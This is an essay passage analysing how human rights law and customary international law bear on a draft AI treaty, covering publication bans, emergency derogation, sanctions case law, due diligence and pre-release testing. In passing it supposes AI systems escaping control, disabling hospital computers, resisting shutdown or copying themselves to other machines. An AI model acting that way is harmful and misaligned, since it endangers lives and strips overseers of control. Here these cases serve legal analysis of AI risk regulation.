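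These articles contain no travel ban, but a government might still decide to take its researchers' passports as the simplest way to keep them from moving to a country outside the treaty. Article 12 of the ICCPR protects the right to leave any country, so the government would have to justify that decision separately. Other parts of the draft strengthen individual rights. Article X prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers, voids contracts that would silence them and requires member states to offer them asylum or humanitarian protection.

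Of the two covenants, the United States has ratified only the ICCPR and China only the ICESCR. An American publication ban would therefore have to satisfy Article 19 of the ICCPR, while a Chinese ban would have to satisfy Article 15 of the ICESCR. Many other governments would have to satisfy both articles. According to *The origin and contested meaning of freedom* (2024), 171 of the 193 UN members have ratified the ICESCR.

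### The test for a lawful restriction

Under Article 19 of the ICCPR, a state may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee explained these conditions in its General comment No. 34 (2011). The Committee's comments do not bind states, but the ICJ said in *Diallo* (2010) that it gives great weight to the Committee's interpretation of the ICCPR.

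A law that restricts expression must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unfettered discretion. The government must also show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat. The restriction must be able to avert that threat, limit expression no more than the available alternatives would, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. The Committee does not allow governments a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights often gives national authorities.

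Two Canadian cases illustrate the test. The Committee rejected a ban on commercial advertising in English because the authorities could have protected the French language in other ways. But it accepted a school district's decision to move a teacher to a non-teaching post after he had published material hostile to a religious community, because the move protected children of that faith.

The ICCPR's article on movement has a similar structure. Its article on privacy prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference without listing the aims that can justify it. The Human Rights Committee interprets this to mean that even a lawful search must be reasonable in the circumstances.

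The ICESCR obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". According to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), this freedom includes choosing the aims and methods of research and cooperating with colleagues abroad. Scientists also have, in principle, a right to publish their results. Under Article 4 of the ICESCR, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right and serve only "the general welfare in a democratic society". The Committee requires states to use the least restrictive effective measure and to meet a strict burden of justification for any limit on the content of research.

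Article 4 does not mention national security, so a government that suppressed research just to keep a military lead would find its ban hard to defend. A government that wanted to prevent mass deaths could rely on general welfare. *The Right to Science* (2021) adds that limits must be consistent with principles such as participation and non-discrimination. That requirement is awkward for a treaty under which two governments initially decide what researchers everywhere may investigate.

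### A ban on publishing training algorithms

Suppose Canada, a party to both covenants, joins the MIRI agreement. Parliament makes it a crime to publish any training method that the treaty's technical body classifies as prohibited. A researcher in Toronto then finds a method that halves the computation needed to train a language model. A week before she plans to publish it, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, uses the draft's emergency power to extend the prohibited category to her work. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

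Canada would argue that its statute gives the limits a basis in law, and that legislators often leave technical lists to specialists, as they do with controlled drugs. Parliament cannot list algorithms that have not been invented yet. The Director-General may use the emergency power only if inaction poses a security risk, and a researcher who is unsure about the limits can ask the technical body for clarification.

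These points don't fully answer the Human Rights Committee's concern about discretion. Article VIII covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce computation, without giving figures. The Director-General decides whether a security risk exists and does not have to give the researcher reasons. Article III does not rule out a second emergency order when the first expires.

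A more precise law might also defeat its own purpose. If the technical body published a rule against one specific change to a training method, every laboratory would learn that the change was worth trying. But if it kept the rule secret, researchers could not know what the law required.

Canada could not punish the researcher for a paper she posted before the change, because Article 15 of the ICCPR prohibits retroactive criminal punishment. It could still order her to remove the paper if the order met the same test of necessity.

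**Legitimate aim.** Preventing a system that could kill large numbers of people serves national security, protects the rights of others and promotes the general welfare. The Human Rights Committee has written that secrecy laws should not generally cover scientific progress, but "generally" leaves room for exceptional dangers. The ban would be much harder to justify if its real purpose were to protect the market position of companies that already had powerful models.

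**Necessity.** The strongest evidence that the ban is necessary is the pace of algorithmic progress. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^24 today. By then, the kind of model the draft treaty was meant to prevent could be trained without supervision. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut the required computation about sevenfold.

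A government cannot recall a method once other people have copied it. Scher and colleagues also warn that, without limits on research, governments might eventually have to monitor consumer computers. On this view, restricting a few thousand specialists intrudes less on society as a whole.

The case against the ban on publication starts from the requirement of a direct and immediate connection between the publication and the harm. The paper from Toronto would make training cheaper, but anyone who used it would still need enough chips and data, and the treaty already controls large clusters of chips. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights supports precaution against serious and irreversible harm, but notes that applying the precautionary principle to research itself is controversial and that the principle applies more broadly to the use of results. A limit on training runs is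 therefore easier to defend than a limit on publication.

Canada would also have to explain why a milder measure would not work, such as delaying the paper, removing the dangerous details or sharing the method only with vetted safety researchers. The ban would become pointless if a laboratory outside the treaty published the same method. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not keep restraining newspapers from reporting the contents of a former spy's memoirs after the book had appeared in the United States.

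**Proportionality.** Supporters can rely on the scale of the possible harm. If the 10 per cent estimate of the probability of extinction is right, delaying a paper does little harm by comparison. But experts disagree about that figure, and a court would need evidence of how much this category of research adds to the danger. The draft's exemptions for specific applications reduce the burden on science, but that burden could last as long as the halt.

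An AI treaty would not by itself justify restricting scientific freedom. When the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights discussed the international drug conventions, which impede research on substances such as cannabis, it treated the research bans as limits on scientific freedom that must satisfy Article 4. It told states to reconcile their drug control and human rights obligations by regularly revising their policies.

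The ban in this example would probably fail, mainly because the Director-General has so much discretion and the researcher has nobody independent to appeal to. A narrower ban might well be lawful. The statute could set a measurable limit, such as covering only methods that reduce training computation by more than a stated factor. Researchers could submit a paper in confidence, receive a reasoned decision within ten days, and publish if the authority did not reply. Reviewing papers in confidence would avoid revealing dangerous methods in a public list.

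The most important addition would be a judge with access to the evidence and to technical experts. Exemptions for safety research and for criticism of the treaty would also make the restriction more proportionate, as would an expiry date for each ban unless the authority renews it with reasons. The duty to submit papers should stay narrow. *The Science Lens*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, warns that requiring public approval for research can itself violate scientific freedom.

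A vote in the Executive Council is a weaker safeguard because neither version of MIRI's draft treaty requires the council to hear the researcher. In the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can end an emergency change by refusing to approve it after thirty days. In the web version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority of a fifteen-member council can keep the change in force.

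### Suspending rights in an emergency

Article 4 of the ICCPR also lets states derogate from, or suspend, some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The government must officially proclaim the emergency, avoid discrimination on grounds such as race or religion, and notify the other parties. It can suspend the rights to free expression, privacy and free movement, but never the bans on torture and retroactive punishment. The ICESCR has no derogation clause, so a government could restrict scientific freedom only under the ordinary test.

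An AI agent that was shutting down hospitals across a country could create such an emergency. A danger that has not yet materialised might also qualify. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), which concerned British measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. The court still ruled against Britain for detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial, because Britain did not detain British suspects who posed a similar threat.

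Derogation is meant to be temporary. It might justify a sudden ban on publication while a government contained an escaped model, but it is a poor basis for a halt that could last for decades.

### The defence that the treaty left no choice

If the researcher works in Amsterdam instead and the Dutch government cannot show that the publication ban is necessary, it may argue that the AI treaty required the ban and left the Netherlands no choice.

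European courts are wary of letting a state use one treaty to avoid its obligations under another. In *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom* (2010), British forces had handed two prisoners to the Iraqi authorities, who could have sentenced them to death. Britain argued that it had no legal alternative. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not enter into an agreement that conflicts with its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights.

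The Court was more generous to Ireland in a case brought by Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish charter company that had leased two planes from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 Ireland impounded one of them under a European Community regulation that implemented UN sanctions, although the company had not tried to evade the sanctions. The company argued that Ireland had exercised discretion, which the Court could review. The Court disagreed, finding that Ireland had only carried out its obligations under Community law.

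Ireland won *Bosphorus Airways v. Ireland* (2005) because the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the European Community protected fundamental rights in a way "equivalent" to the system of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court therefore presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention. An applicant can rebut this presumption by showing that protection was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case. The legal scholar Tobias Lock explains that the presumption applies only if the state had no discretion.

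Some judges at the European Court of Human Rights disliked the presumption. One objection, made in a separate opinion, was that nobody can assess proportionality without examining the facts of the case. Judge Georg Ress wrote in his own opinion that protection is manifestly deficient if there has been no adequate review, for example because the Community's court lacked jurisdiction.

### Orders from the Security Council

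A state's argument that it had no choice is strongest when the UN Security Council ordered it to act, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. In *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), British forces in Iraq had held a man for more than three years without charge. Britain relied on a Security Council resolution that authorised "all necessary measures" to maintain security. The European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly and explicitly. The Court found that the resolution allowed internment but did not require it, so Britain's obligations under the Charter did not conflict with the right to liberty, and Britain had violated that right.

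The language was clearer in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012). Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman whom the UN had listed as a supporter of al-Qaeda, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. A resolution required states to deny listed people entry and transit, so for about six years he could not leave the enclave without Swiss permission. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 after finding no basis for the accusations, but the government did not tell the UN sanctions committee until 2009.

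The Court accepted that the resolution expressly required the travel ban. It still found that Switzerland had violated Nada's rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, because Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not done enough to adapt it to his situation. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the Charter prevailed over the Convention.

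De Koker (2016) describes the next major case, *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland*, as another potential conflict between a resolution and the Convention. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Council had ordered states to freeze "without delay" assets connected with Saddam Hussein's government. Swiss courts dismissed a challenge from an Iraqi businessman and his company because they considered Switzerland bound by the resolution. The courts checked that the names were on the UN list, but not whether the names belonged there.

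The Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights* reports that the Grand Chamber found, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing because there had been no meaningful judicial review. European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016) adds that the authorities had a duty to ensure that a listing was not arbitrary before they enforced it. The Court read the UN resolution as allowing this check because the text did not expressly exclude it. Judge Angelika Nussberger dissented, arguing that the text left no room for it. Her objection has force, since it is hard to freeze assets without delay if a proper hearing must come first.

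In *Kadi* (2008), the EU Court of Justice took a more direct approach, holding that no international agreement could override the fundamental rights on which the EU's legal order rests. The UN had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and an EU regulation froze his assets. The Court reviewed the EU regulation, not the UN resolution, and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or given him an effective chance to contest it. The Court let the freeze continue for up to three months so the EU could correct these faults. The EU listed him again, but in 2013 the Court ruled for him a second time because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations.

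### What this means for an international AI body

A Dutch court that followed these cases would first ask how much freedom the AI treaty left the government. Much of the MIRI draft leaves governments a lot of freedom. Article IX requires penalties that are proportionate and sufficient to deter, so a government that imprisoned someone for ten years over a blog post could not claim that the treaty required it. The draft also lets a researcher's home state supervise interviews with the researcher. After *Nada*, a European government would be expected to use that power, for example by having its own official present and allowing the researcher a lawyer.

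The technical body's classifications leave members much less freedom. If the body prohibits a training method, each member must prevent work on it. The Netherlands might then invoke the *Bosphorus* presumption, but it would have to show that the body protects rights about as well as the Convention does. The MIRI draft gives researchers no court to appeal to, and the Executive Council that supervises the body consists of governments. The presumption would therefore probably not apply, and judges would examine the ban in full.

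They could try to avoid a conflict, as the European Court did in *Al-Dulimi*, by reading the treaty as allowing national judges to check a classification for arbitrariness. Articles VIII to X do not exclude such checks. If the final treaty expressly prohibited them, the Netherlands would have to breach either the AI treaty or the Convention. It could not rely on the UN Charter, because a body created by an AI treaty does not have the Security Council's authority. The Council could change this by ordering states to enforce the classifications, but after *Kadi*, EU courts would still review the EU measures implementing the order.

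These remedies are strongest in Europe. Elsewhere the best precedent is *Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium* (2008), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered a UN travel ban and asset freeze on a couple living in Belgium. Only the UN sanctions committee could remove their names from its list, but Belgium had supplied the names before completing its own criminal investigation. The Human Rights Committee found that Belgium had violated the couple's rights to freedom of movement and privacy. Similarly, a government that gave the AI body a researcher's name on weak evidence could be responsible for the consequences.

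The United States and China have not accepted the procedures that let individuals complain under the covenants. An American researcher would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. A Chinese researcher would be unlikely to get an independent ruling against the government. The two countries with the most power over the AI body would therefore face less pressure from international courts than its European members.

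Pressure from courts can change an international body. In 2009, after the first *Kadi* judgment, the UN Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council.

An AI treaty could give researchers a similar reviewer from the start, with the power to lift a classification. If an emergency order only delayed a paper, a hearing within the thirty-day period might be enough. A court would need the power to decide whether the order was lawful before anyone went to prison for ignoring it.

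## Duties to prevent AI harm that exist without a treaty

The human rights treaties that limit how far a government may restrict AI research also require it to protect people's lives. Customary international law separately requires it to keep activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. An AI treaty would add to these duties, which governments already have whether or not they join it. The existing duties are general, though, and don't specify when a model is too dangerous to release.

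### The duty to prevent harm to other states

The customary duty developed from disputes between neighbouring states. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged farmland across the border in Washington State, and the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury in another state.

The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

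In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since Albania controlled the area where any direct proof would be. A state harmed by a foreign AI system would also have trouble getting direct proof, because the most useful evidence would be on a company's servers in another country.

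*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and supervise both public bodies and private companies. If a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, the state must assess that risk beforehand, although its own law determines what the assessment covers. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly, but not that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution.

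This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes every reasonable effort does not breach it even if the harm occurs. A state can also be in breach when no significant harm has been proved. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along the San Juan River without an environmental impact assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

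### Knowledge, capacity and the gravity of the risk

Lawyers call the effort that a state owes "due diligence". *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), takes two conditions for this duty from the *Corfu Channel* case. The state must know about the potential harm and have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it by reasonable action.

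The ICJ considered capacity most fully in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). Serbia had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces that massacred more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, but did nothing to restrain them. The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, whether or not its efforts would have succeeded. By the same reasoning, the United States, which can legislate for most of the leading AI developers and employs people who can test their models, would have to do more than a small country that only hosts a data centre.

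Knowledge is the harder condition to meet for AI, because a developer usually learns of a dangerous capability long before its government does. In the earlier example of an agent that disabled hospital computers in Shanghai, the US government had known about the agent for weeks, which made China's claim fairly simple. If only the company had known, the claim would depend on whether the United States had a duty to find out. The duty in *Corfu Channel* covers what a state knowingly allows, while *Pulp Mills* requires a state to investigate before a hazardous activity starts. A duty to test AI models fits *Pulp Mills* much better.

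The gravity of the possible harm also affects the standard, so an unlikely danger can be legally relevant if the harm would be disastrous. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm define risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of leading international lawyers, used a similar definition in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

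The ICJ called the diligence required for climate change "stringent" and asked for heightened vigilance, partly because the best available science had "indisputably established" the risk. Science has not established the risk of human extinction from AI in the same way. The scale of the possible harm is a reason to demand more of governments, but expert disagreement makes it difficult to demand any particular measure. Governments would find it harder to cite that disagreement if a specific model had already helped testers break into a power grid's control system.

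### Harm outside the environment

Most modern cases on the duty to prevent harm concern the environment, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends further. Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations*, takes the broad view that states have long had to protect the legal rights and interests of other states. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* similarly reads the 2025 opinion as accepting due diligence as a general principle. The facts of *Corfu Channel* support this broad view, since the harm there was to warships and their crews.

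On the narrow view, due diligence only sets how much effort a state must make under some other rule. The ICJ's 2025 wording also fits this view, because the Court consistently described a duty to prevent harm "to the environment". The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. That might include an epidemic started with an AI system's help, but it would not include a collapse in share prices.

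The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, to lead the project. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asked whether the International Court of Justice had allowed for the possibility of a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to other duties. According to UNIDIR, she acknowledged in her first report, in 2026, that the legal character of due diligence is unclear.

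State positions on cyber operations are the best evidence of how governments might treat AI, because both involve private actors, shared networks and damage that crosses borders in seconds. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that, as a voluntary norm, no state should knowingly let anyone on its territory use information technology to commit internationally wrongful acts. A successor group explained in 2021 that a state has the required knowledge if it is aware of the activity or if another state has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable steps to stop the activity, but it does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

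Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding obligation in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said it is. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have said or implied that there is not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule.

The voluntary label does not rule out a duty, since governments can endorse as good practice something they are already obliged to do. But they probably would not have spent years negotiating over the matter if they had all thought that *Corfu Channel* settled it. The 2021 explanation also fits autonomous AI poorly, because it describes a state or non-state actor using technology to commit a wrongful act, and an agent that has escaped its developer has no such user.

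The customary duty therefore probably covers physical damage from an AI system that a government knows to be dangerous. There is also a strong case that *Corfu Channel* applies to a cyberattack on foreign hospitals that the government knows about, although the United States might dispute the rule. A duty to search for unknown dangers in privately developed software has much less support.

### The duty to protect life

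Human rights law requires states to protect people from private actors as well as from their own officials. The usual starting point is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, wounded the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that police who know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk to the life" of an identified person must take reasonable measures, provided this does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The family lost on this point because the police had not had enough evidence of such a risk.

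Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, cite *Osman* to argue that states must protect humans from AI as individuals, as communities and "as a species". The case is weak support for so broad a duty, because it concerned named people and an immediate threat. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is a better precedent, because the state's duty did not depend on officials knowing who would die. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people in the slum below it, two years after experts had warned the authorities. The Court found a violation of the right to life. It held that a state that permits a dangerous activity must regulate its licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must require practical measures to protect the people nearby.

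The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similarly broad view in General comment No. 36, on the right to life. It wrote that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private parties, and that they can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons without first establishing that the weapons comply with the right to life. The Committee did not discuss the danger that a civilian AI model might escape human control.

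Courts have since applied human rights law to climate change, a danger that affects everyone. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was doing too little about rising temperatures. The European Court ruled for the association under the right to private and family life, so it did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated the right to life. Switzerland had wide discretion over how to cut its emissions but much less over whether to do so, and it had not set an adequate limit on its total emissions. It was enough that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the association did not have to prove that better policies would have prevented it.

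In its 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights asked states to meet an enhanced standard of due diligence, including close supervision of companies whose activities cause emissions. It also recognised a peremptory norm against conduct that irreversibly damages the balance of the ecosystem. Verfassungsblog's *When Custom Binds All States* (2025) points out that the ICJ did not recognise such a norm in its own opinion a few weeks later.

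Both courts could rely on decades of published climate science and on targets that states had already accepted. A court considering AI would have neither, so it would find it much easier to require a government to have a serious policy than to identify the right limit for a training run.

### People in other countries

A model trained in California could kill people in France, but human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people within its own jurisdiction. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by six young people in Portugal against 32 other states because the effects of a state's greenhouse gas emissions on people abroad did not bring those people within its jurisdiction.

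The Inter-American Court had taken the opposite approach in a 2017 opinion on the environment. In its view, people abroad come within a state's jurisdiction if the state effectively controls the activity that caused the violation of their rights. The UN Human Rights Committee also treats people outside a state's territory as within its jurisdiction if the state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" way.

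The United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and rejects the Human Rights Committee's broad view of jurisdiction. Customary international law is therefore the more promising basis for a claim when an American model causes harm in another country. If the harm occurred in France, for example, France would be claiming for an injury to itself and would not have to show that the victims were under American jurisdiction.

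### The argument for a duty to regulate extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, combine several of these rules into a more ambitious claim in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They argue that states already have an obligation to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps.

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the probability is not zero.
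2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under it, scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm.
3. The principle applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment, and it requires states to act rather than merely allowing them to.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain dangers, including those that private companies create.
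5. States must therefore assess and regulate the risk from AI now, without waiting for proof.

Druzin and colleagues give a conventional account of the danger, in which an AI system pursuing a badly specified goal might resist attempts to switch it off, and people might get only one chance to prevent this. They need to show that the law imposes a duty under this kind of uncertainty, but not that such a disaster is probable.

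#### Precaution as a legal rule

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which is not a treaty. Under this principle, a government that faces a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment may not delay "cost-effective measures" just because the science is uncertain. The principle doesn't specify which measures a state must take.

Considerable legal authority supports Druzin and colleagues in giving precaution some legal force. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that due diligence includes a precautionary approach when there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which followed a cyanide spill at a gold mine, the European Court of Human Rights referred to precaution when it faulted Romania for not assessing the risks properly. Several environmental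 treaties include the precautionary principle, and EU courts have treated it as a duty to act.

There is also substantial authority to the contrary, most of it cited in the article's own footnotes. The 2011 chamber saw only "a trend" towards making precaution customary law. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle, and the WTO's Appellate Body had earlier doubted its status outside environmental law. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that precaution might help to interpret a treaty but refused to make Uruguay prove that its mills were safe. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to bear that burden, but acknowledge that this version of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

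The step from the environment to AI is the weakest part of the argument. Much of the article's evidence from health and trade law shows that states are permitted to take precautions, not that they are required to. Under the WTO agreement on food safety, for example, a government "may" adopt provisional measures when the science is insufficient. That would help a state defend a ban on a risky AI product against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige the state to impose the ban. The EU cases do impose duties, but those duties arise under EU law.

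The argument would be stronger if it relied less on precaution as an independent principle. In 2025 the ICJ included precautionary measures, "if necessary", in the due diligence that states owe under customary international law. The Human Rights Committee likewise uses precaution to explain what the right to life requires against environmental threats. A lawyer could argue that either duty requires similar care with AI, without first proving that precaution is binding everywhere.

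#### An unknown probability

Almost every technology carries some risk, so a non-zero probability of harm cannot be enough to trigger a duty. The ITLOS chamber's threshold of "plausible indications" is better because it requires evidence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. The survey is an indication of danger, but it records opinions and doesn't show which models or methods create the risk.

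Critics of AI regulation argue that the costs of regulating are more certain than the benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating for extinction risk would obstruct an extraordinarily useful technology, and that regulators should wait until they know more. These costs also matter under the right to life, because AI may help develop medicines or detect epidemics.

Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle. Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, where he thinks a large margin of safety makes sense. He still wants governments to achieve that margin in the least costly way. The argument therefore supports mandatory testing and incident reports much better than a halt that might last for decades.

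#### Foreseeability

Governments would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned them. The British deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year, at the Bletchley Park summit, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

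A general warning, though, may not make a particular failure to act unlawful. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered dangers to low-lying islands that were 10 to 15 years away. The majority did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. It instead found violations of their rights to private and family life and to culture. A government could make the same argument about superintelligence if it had a credible plan and time to carry it out. Its defence would be much weaker if its own testers had reported that a model about to go on sale could evade shutdown.

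#### Who could bring a case

Druzin and colleagues think human rights bodies are a practical place to test their argument, because many can already hear complaints. This works best against countries that have accepted the complaint procedures. The United States and China have not accepted them under either UN covenant. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would be a plausible defendant before the European Court of Human Rights.

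A claimant would also have to qualify as a victim. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the individual women could not show that climate change affected them intensely enough, and the case succeeded only because the Court let their association sue. The Court stressed that it made this exception because of the special features of climate change. Extinction would affect everyone equally, so a claim about it looks like a complaint on behalf of the general public, which the Court does not normally allow.

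A government could bring a claim under customary international law, but it would need a court with jurisdiction over the other state. The ICJ held in 2025 that states owe their customary duties on the climate to the international community as a whole, so a state can object to a breach even if the breach did not damage it. No court has said the same about AI. Such duties are known as obligations *erga omnes*, and the International Law Commission took up their identification as a separate topic in July 2026, according to its list of recent developments.

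No one appears to have published a reply to Druzin and colleagues as of late 2026. Without responding to them, Sayapin (2026) makes a related argument in *International Law for a Fragile World* that AI changes the conditions in which harm occurs and in which lawyers can attribute responsibility for it.

A modest version of Druzin and colleagues' conclusion is persuasive. A government with major AI developers on its territory probably must not ignore evidence of a lethal danger, and it should have some means of finding and acting on such evidence. The sources do not yet establish a duty to adopt any particular safety rule. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, and a treaty could add the most on that question.

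### Testing before release, with and without a treaty

Suppose a Canadian company plans to release a model that it trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company has run its own safety tests, and the Canadian government has not examined them. Another state thinks Canada should have required an independent test.

Now suppose both states belong to a treaty with this clause: "No Party shall permit the release of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP until an accredited laboratory has tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and has sent the results to the Secretariat."

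| Question | Existing law | The treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Does Canada have to require a test? | Probably, if it has reason to expect serious harm | Yes, because the model exceeds the threshold |
| Who must carry out the test? | Canada can choose, and might accept the company's own tests | An accredited laboratory |
| What must the test cover? | Whatever is reasonable for the risk | The ability to carry out cyberattacks |
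| Can other states see the results? | Perhaps, if Canada has to notify or consult them about a serious risk | Yes, if the Secretariat shares them |
| What must a complaining state prove? | The risk, what Canada knew or should have known, and what it could reasonably have done | The amount of training computation and the absence of the required test |

Under existing law, the dispute could last for years and depend on expert evidence about how dangerous the model looked at the time. Canada could argue that the company's tests were good enough, and a court might well agree. The treaty clause replaces the duty to make reasonable efforts with a duty to enforce a specific condition, so Canada breaches its obligation on the day of release even if the model proves harmless.

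A fixed threshold also misses some dangerous models. The clause does not cover a model that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, even if a more efficient training method made it better at cyberattacks than the larger one. If Canada knew this, its general duty of due diligence could still require a test. The treaty would not displace customary law just by regulating the same subject, as the ICJ ruled about the climate treaties. The two kinds of rule are useful together because the threshold is easy to enforce and the general duty covers dangers that the negotiators did not foresee.

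### How treaty standards can raise the duty of care

A treaty can also change what the general duty requires. The ICJ said in 2025 that due diligence takes account of scientific and technological information as well as "relevant rules and international standards". These standards need not be binding. According to Verfassungsblog, they may include decisions by treaty conferences and recommended technical norms and practices, though the legal weight of each decision depends on its content and on state support for it. ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber said in 2011 that measures once considered diligent may become inadequate as knowledge improves.

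Suppose the AI treaty's technical body publishes an optional method for checking whether a model can copy itself to other computers. If most parties adopt it and it costs little, a party that uses no comparable test will struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization could have the same effect, even without a treaty. A poorer state might still meet its duty with a simpler test, because due diligence depends partly on capacity.

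The effect on states outside a treaty is more controversial. The ICJ held that customary duties on the climate are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025) observes that a country that leaves the Paris Agreement, as the United States has done, still has legal duties on the climate. A non-party may meet its customary duties by cooperating with the treaty parties in an equivalent way. On Verfassungsblog's reading, a non-party that doesn't cooperate has to show that its own policies meet the customary standard.

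An AI treaty would have a similar effect only if it had broad support. Nearly every state has joined the UN climate convention, so its standards are good evidence of what governments generally consider reasonable. An agreement among twelve countries would be much weaker evidence, particularly if the United States and China had both refused to join. The 10^25 threshold itself would not bind states outside the treaty, but they would have difficulty defending the release of a powerful model without any testing when a dozen governments had shown that testing was possible and affordable.

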